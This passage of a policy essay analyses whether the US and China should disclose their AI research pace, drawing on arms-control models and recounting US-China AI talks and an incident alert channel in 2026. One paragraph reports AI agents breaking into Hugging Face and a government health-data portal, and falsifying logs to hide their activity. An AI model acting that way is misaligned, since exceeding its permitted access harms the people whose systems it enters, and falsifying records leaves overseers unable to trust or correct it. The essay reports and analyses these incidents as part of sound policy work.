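The effect of truthful disclosure depends on whether the state is ahead and whether its research is accelerating:

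| | Not accelerating | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Calms a rival that feared a sudden jump | Gives the rival time to prepare, but also a reason to attack |
| **Laggard** | Reassures the leader, but exposes weakness | Warns the leader that its advantage is shrinking |

A leading state that isn't accelerating has the most to gain from disclosure. If the United States could show that its AI research hadn't sped up, Beijing would still be behind but would have less reason to fear that it was running out of time to act.

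If the leader is accelerating, the effect of disclosure depends largely on how far the acceleration has gone. Suppose it will add 30 percentage points to the leader's chance of victory, well above Powell's threshold of about 11 points for a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the rival finds out only when the whole shift is about to arrive, there is no peaceful way to compensate for it. If the shift comes in ten visible steps of 3 points, the leader can offer a concession at each step.

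A lagging state that discloses its slow progress reveals that it is weak. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air. War on the Rocks notes that the proposal promised the Americans an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's relative weakness.

A laggard that is catching up quickly has little reason to say so. The leader might speed up in response, or attack to preserve its lead.

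### Inspections that reveal targets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states don't simply let each other inspect their weapons. In their model, one state decides whether to invest in weapons, which may not work, and whether to admit inspectors. The other state watches and can offer a settlement or take costly action, such as launching air strikes or building up its own forces.

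An arms control deal works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worthwhile, and don't learn so much that their own state would be better off attacking. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to bomb it.

Suppose a state gains 30 from undetected cheating and loses 20 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 60%. Without inspections, its rival gets 50 from peace and 35 from attacking, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection adds 2 to the value of attacking. Peace is then worth at least as much as attacking up to a 75% chance of detection, so a deal can work between 60% and 75%. If each increase adds 3 instead, the upper limit falls to 50%, which is too low to ensure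 compliance, so no deal is possible.

In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that had hidden the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

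The superpowers worked around the problem in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled for less access and a sensor to check missiles leaving a plant. The sensor could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

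The trade-off is probably worse for AI research. Visiting a missile factory doesn't give an inspector's state missiles, but an inspector who sees a better training method may be able to copy it. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone finds out immediately when a state's new weapons work. A state might keep a successful AI programme secret, so inspectors would have to detect it before it succeeded.

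Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose fewer secrets in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, so inspections of American AI should reveal less. But that advantage shrinks as AI companies take on more military work, and it would not help China. A neutral inspector could protect secrets by reporting only whether a state was complying, as long as neither side thought the other had recruited the inspector's staff.

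### Deterrence by doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) argues that even error-free inspections can encourage arming. In its model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, a hawk who would attack in any case, or an opportunist who would attack only if the small power seemed unarmed.

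With full disclosure, an opportunist will attack an unarmed small power, so the small power tries to arm. If nobody can see whether it has weapons, the opportunist may hold back in case it does, and the small power has less need to build them. An armed small power may also keep quiet, because there is a small chance that its leader would share weapons with terrorists, and revealing them could frighten the big power into attacking.

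Whether doubt is useful depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even in full view, the big power should prefer inspections. If they cost somewhat less, every type of big-power leader can be better off with doubt. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power speak first. In one outcome, opportunists demand inspections, which leads the small power to arm. Doves send a conciliatory message, but so do hawks, who want their target to stay unarmed.

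Coe and Vaynman give Saddam Hussein as one example, citing evidence that he refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. They reject the common version of this story, in which he was bluffing to deter Iran. They rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, including captured recordings in which Iraqi officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. On either account, Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out even when it had no banned weapons to hide.

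The theory fits AI research only partly. A hidden chemical weapon can hurt an invader, but unfinished AI research protects nobody and may provoke an attack. China also has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need to keep rivals unsure about its AI to deter an invasion. Disclosure's effect on a laggard's effort is more relevant. Beijing would have more reason to speed up if shared test results showed that China was far behind and it expected Washington to exploit this.

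### Secrets that lose their value

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) consider a state with a secret military capability during a long peacetime rivalry. Revealing the capability could gain the state political influence, but its rival may then find a countermeasure. If the state stays silent, its rival will bargain as though the capability didn't exist. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability it could replace, especially if it doubts that its rival could counter it.

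Their main case is submarine warfare in the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recounts that as Western methods of hunting submarines improved, Soviet missile submarines moved closer to home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. He adds that concealment has military drawbacks, since crews who can't practise with a secret weapon may use it badly.

A software flaw fits this theory almost perfectly because it loses its value once the rival patches it. A faster pace of research fits less well because it doesn't slow down when a rival hears about it, although the rival may copy the methods behind it or try to sabotage them.

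Holmes suggests revealing what a weapon can do while hiding its technical details. METR's assessment of Anthropic similarly gave an estimate of the company's pace but left out most of the best evidence. The omission protects the company's methods but makes the estimate hard for a rival to check. A developer might reveal more about an old method once it had a better one, but the rival would then see only the previous generation of research.

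### Why a government's word is not enough

A government has reason to understate its progress if it fears sabotage, and to overstate it if it wants to deter an attack or attract allies. Its rival can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive is stronger.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think it was far behind and give up. Instead, the United States built missiles faster, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990.

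Some governments have both motives at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one enemy that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if the country were becoming strong. Revealing either condition could provoke an attack, so the country may prefer to reveal neither. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) finds that states can have reason to keep each other guessing about their strength even though this creates a risk of war.

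Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly accelerating its AI research. If 95% of innocent states and 90% of guilty ones would deny doing so, the rival's denial lowers that estimate only to about 29%.

A rival may also distrust true statements, because a state may choose them for their effect. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, has suggested that the United States consider revealing some secret capabilities so that rivals spend money on countermeasures. A Chinese analyst who knew this might wonder whether an American report of faster AI research was meant to make China waste money.

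Talk can still help if both sides mostly want the same thing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would probably both prefer that neither arms, but each fears the other will. Without communication, an arms race can be certain. If very few governments are determined to arm whatever happens, unverified messages can bring the chance of a race close to zero. For this to work between Washington and Beijing, each would have to believe that the other would rather not race, and American promises of AI dominance make that harder to believe.

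A statement also deserves more weight if lying can be punished. American law punishes false statements in the documents a company files to go public, so Anthropic's statement in such a document that it had met its acceleration threshold is better evidence than the same claim in a press release. But Beijing cannot use it to rule out a much larger speed-up.

### When disclosure would help

Disclosure is more likely to calm a rival if it is mutual, since a state that discloses alone gets nothing comparable in return. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm, so each must be able to check the other without revealing too much about itself.

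The checks don't have to be perfect, but they have to work against states that understate their progress as well as those that overstate it. Test scores might expose a state that exaggerates, but not one that hides its best model.

Starting disclosure before a large gap opens helps because the leader has less to admit, the laggard has more time to respond, and any concessions can be small. Early reporting also creates a record, so it is a warning sign if a developer suddenly stops reporting.

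States should disclose only what a rival needs to judge the pace of research, and keep training methods and security weaknesses secret. Even this may be difficult for a country with a small programme. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that combining monitoring with security is harder for relatively small nuclear forces. Similarly, a country with three important data centres exposes a far larger share of its programme by opening one than a country with thirty does.

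The two sides also need to agree in advance on a response if the evidence shows that one of them really is accelerating, such as a pause that both can verify. In the earlier example of war, attacking today is worth 5 to the threatened state. If a pause keeps its chance of winning unchanged for a year, the state can keep its 0.6 this year and still attack next year, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.1. Waiting is then slightly better, even if the state expects the acceleration to resume. But the state has to know that the pause is real and get enough notice before the pause ends.

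Governments might also fail to carry out the response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations of arms control agreements and keeps honouring the agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a rule started a pause automatically at a particular threshold, governments would have less room to hesitate, but someone would still have to confirm that the developer had reached the threshold.

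### A close race with nothing hidden

Emery-Xu and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to these conditions. They model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a certain research capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows its progress. If the winner has put too little effort into safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both equally.

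The result depends on how much a small lead matters, which they call decisiveness. A state whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mk))

Here m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the state's chance of winning is about 55% if m is 2, but 88% if m is 20.

When two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less and take more care if the gap between them is large, but cut corners if it is small, because a little extra speed could decide the race. In one set of simulations, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

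The size of the lead can greatly affect the risk of disaster. Suppose that even the smallest lead guarantees victory and that losing is 90% as bad as a disaster. A leader ahead in capability by 0.45 then takes enough care to have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, while one ahead by 0.09 takes only enough for a 10% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example. Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. This case shows that public evidence of a close race can make a government hurry, but the case is weak evidence about disasters.

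In Emery-Xu and colleagues' public-information scenario, disclosure is mutual, perfectly reliable and limited to research capability, and it happens before either state chooses. It can still make both states less safe, even if the gap between them is small. The missing condition is an agreed response, since the states in this model can't make agreements. The researchers say that information might play a different role if states could make them.

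*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines one possible agreement, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up a particular kind of technology. When being first is very valuable, this agreement prevents a race only if the gap between the states is within a certain range. More reassuringly, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

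The danger in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is an accident, and neither state can attack the other. Their result therefore shows that a measure that reduced the risk of attack could still raise the risk of a disaster, but not that disclosure would cause a preventive attack.

Their history of the atomic bomb suggests that states may need to begin disclosure while the best route to a technology is still unclear, as well as before one of them is far ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much a small lead was worth, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the race became more dangerous.

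The gap between American and Chinese models is small and Trump talks of winning, so Beijing may believe that the race is both close and decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to do the most harm under those two conditions. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can itself increase the danger. If the American government published evidence of a close race while insisting that the winner would take everything, it would give China a reason to skip safety tests.

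## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but the agreement does not require them to disclose how fast their research is going. Reaching it took more than two years, and in mid-November 2026 the warning channel was still not working.

### From Geneva to Mythos

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and authorised talks between their officials, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides publicly called the talks "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily. But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American controls on chip exports, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

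The two sides also disagreed about what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion in 2024, when the United States was ahead and already restricting China's supply of chips. A limit on both countries could have preserved the American lead.

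In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a smaller promise than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it, because armed forces could still use AI to analyse warning signals and leave the decision to a person. Neither state had to reveal anything or admit inspectors, which probably made agreement easier. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found it not particularly interested.

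The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI.

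A model that could already break into banks and hospitals thus did more to restart the talks than two years of warnings about future AI. That is discouraging for anyone who wants the two governments to discuss research acceleration, because acceleration is harder to demonstrate than an ability to hack.

### The September summit

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. China's Commerce Ministry later said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead a regular AI dialogue and had held its first session during that week's trade talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue before the end*).

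Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published almost identical accounts of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
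| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese texts still use "AI". Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the dialogue's American name doesn't mean that the governments are negotiating over AI that is far more capable than humans.

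The lack of detail is a bigger problem. Stan found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

### What happened in November

Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but he gave no start date for the channel.

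Days before Trump and Xi met again, Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* reported that the channel was not yet operational. People familiar with the discussions didn't explain the delay, but said senior officials had so far mostly contacted each other directly. Direct contact may be enough when an official knows whom to call and the other side answers, but it is a weak arrangement for a late-night emergency.

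Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

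In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". An army could keep a promise about major operations and still let machines choose thousands of individual targets. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer still, with Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

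It is unclear whether the formal exchange due in November took place. Officials had planned further AI discussions around the summit, and the leaders talked about AI. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any results from one, such as shared testing methods. There is also no public sign that the alert channel has started working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

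### What the channel would carry

The two governments would most likely use the channel if an AI agent broke into foreign computer systems without orders. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notices.

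Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Such accidents have already happened. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and they falsified logs to conceal what they were doing. According to Australia, an OpenAI agent also broke into a portal that holds government health data.

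If the July agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders using an American company's models and covering their tracks. This is roughly what they would expect from an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

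Officials may also have fixed ideas about who is responsible. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, but the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins came from American ones. An official who believed Bessent might blame China for the next accident before anyone investigated it.

A warning helps most if it arrives before the victim discovers the break-in, because a real attacker would rarely give itself away. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a break-in is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington gives early notice of 80% of accidents, but sends a false notice as cover for only 5% of deliberate attacks. If Beijing receives early notice, its estimate falls to 4%. If it doesn't, its estimate rises to 76%, because it would have expected to hear about an accident.

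A channel that usually works can therefore lead Beijing to take silence as a sign of guilt, even when Washington is silent only because it doesn't know what has happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows how long a developer can take to find out. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. If developers are usually that slow, and Washington can give early notice of only 20% of accidents, an early notice lowers Beijing's estimate to about 14% and silence raises it only to about 44%. Beijing would then be right to infer less from silence, but it would also get far fewer useful warnings.

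### What the agreements leave out

The United States and China have not announced any agreement on the speed of AI research, the models that companies use internally, or large training runs. They also have not announced any way for either side to check the other's statements about its research.

Bessent's plan to share testing methods comes closest to addressing hidden research acceleration, but it concerns models that companies intend to release, not those they keep for their own research. Sisson's category of research accidents would cover an experiment that went badly wrong, but not one that went far better than expected.

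Bessent's public account of what the leaders had agreed on AI covered military decisions but not the pace of research, even though there was recent news about that pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic had appeared two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, and Anthropic disclosed on the day of Bessent's speech that it had met its acceleration threshold.

American officials have said why they don't want to go much further. Bessent says the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead", and that American laboratories' frontier work is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, accepts dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

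Beijing has its own reasons for caution. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may work in Washington, but it also confirms to Beijing that answering American questions about research could help a rival.

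The chip dispute adds to this suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. It had also just signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. China's Foreign Ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. Leaving export controls out of the incident talks made it easier to agree on a channel. Leaving them out of talks about training runs would be much harder, because Chinese developers' chip supply limits the size of the runs they can attempt.

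Some Americans also fear a trap. Remler doubts China's claim that it isn't pursuing AGI, and warns of a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that people in the American AI world find it hard to believe that China is focusing on practical uses of AI, and wonder whether this is cover for an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

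Analysts disagree about how far the talks can go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the limit, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve talks. Sisson is more hopeful that a modest agreement could lead to later ones. Bessent has said that advances in AI will require the two countries to manage new kinds of risk.

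More ambitious agreements would need officials who could carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. If each government required its companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, it could later ask them to report large jumps in research speed through the same system. The two governments would then have to decide whether such a jump counted as an incident and whether telling a rival about it was worth the risk.
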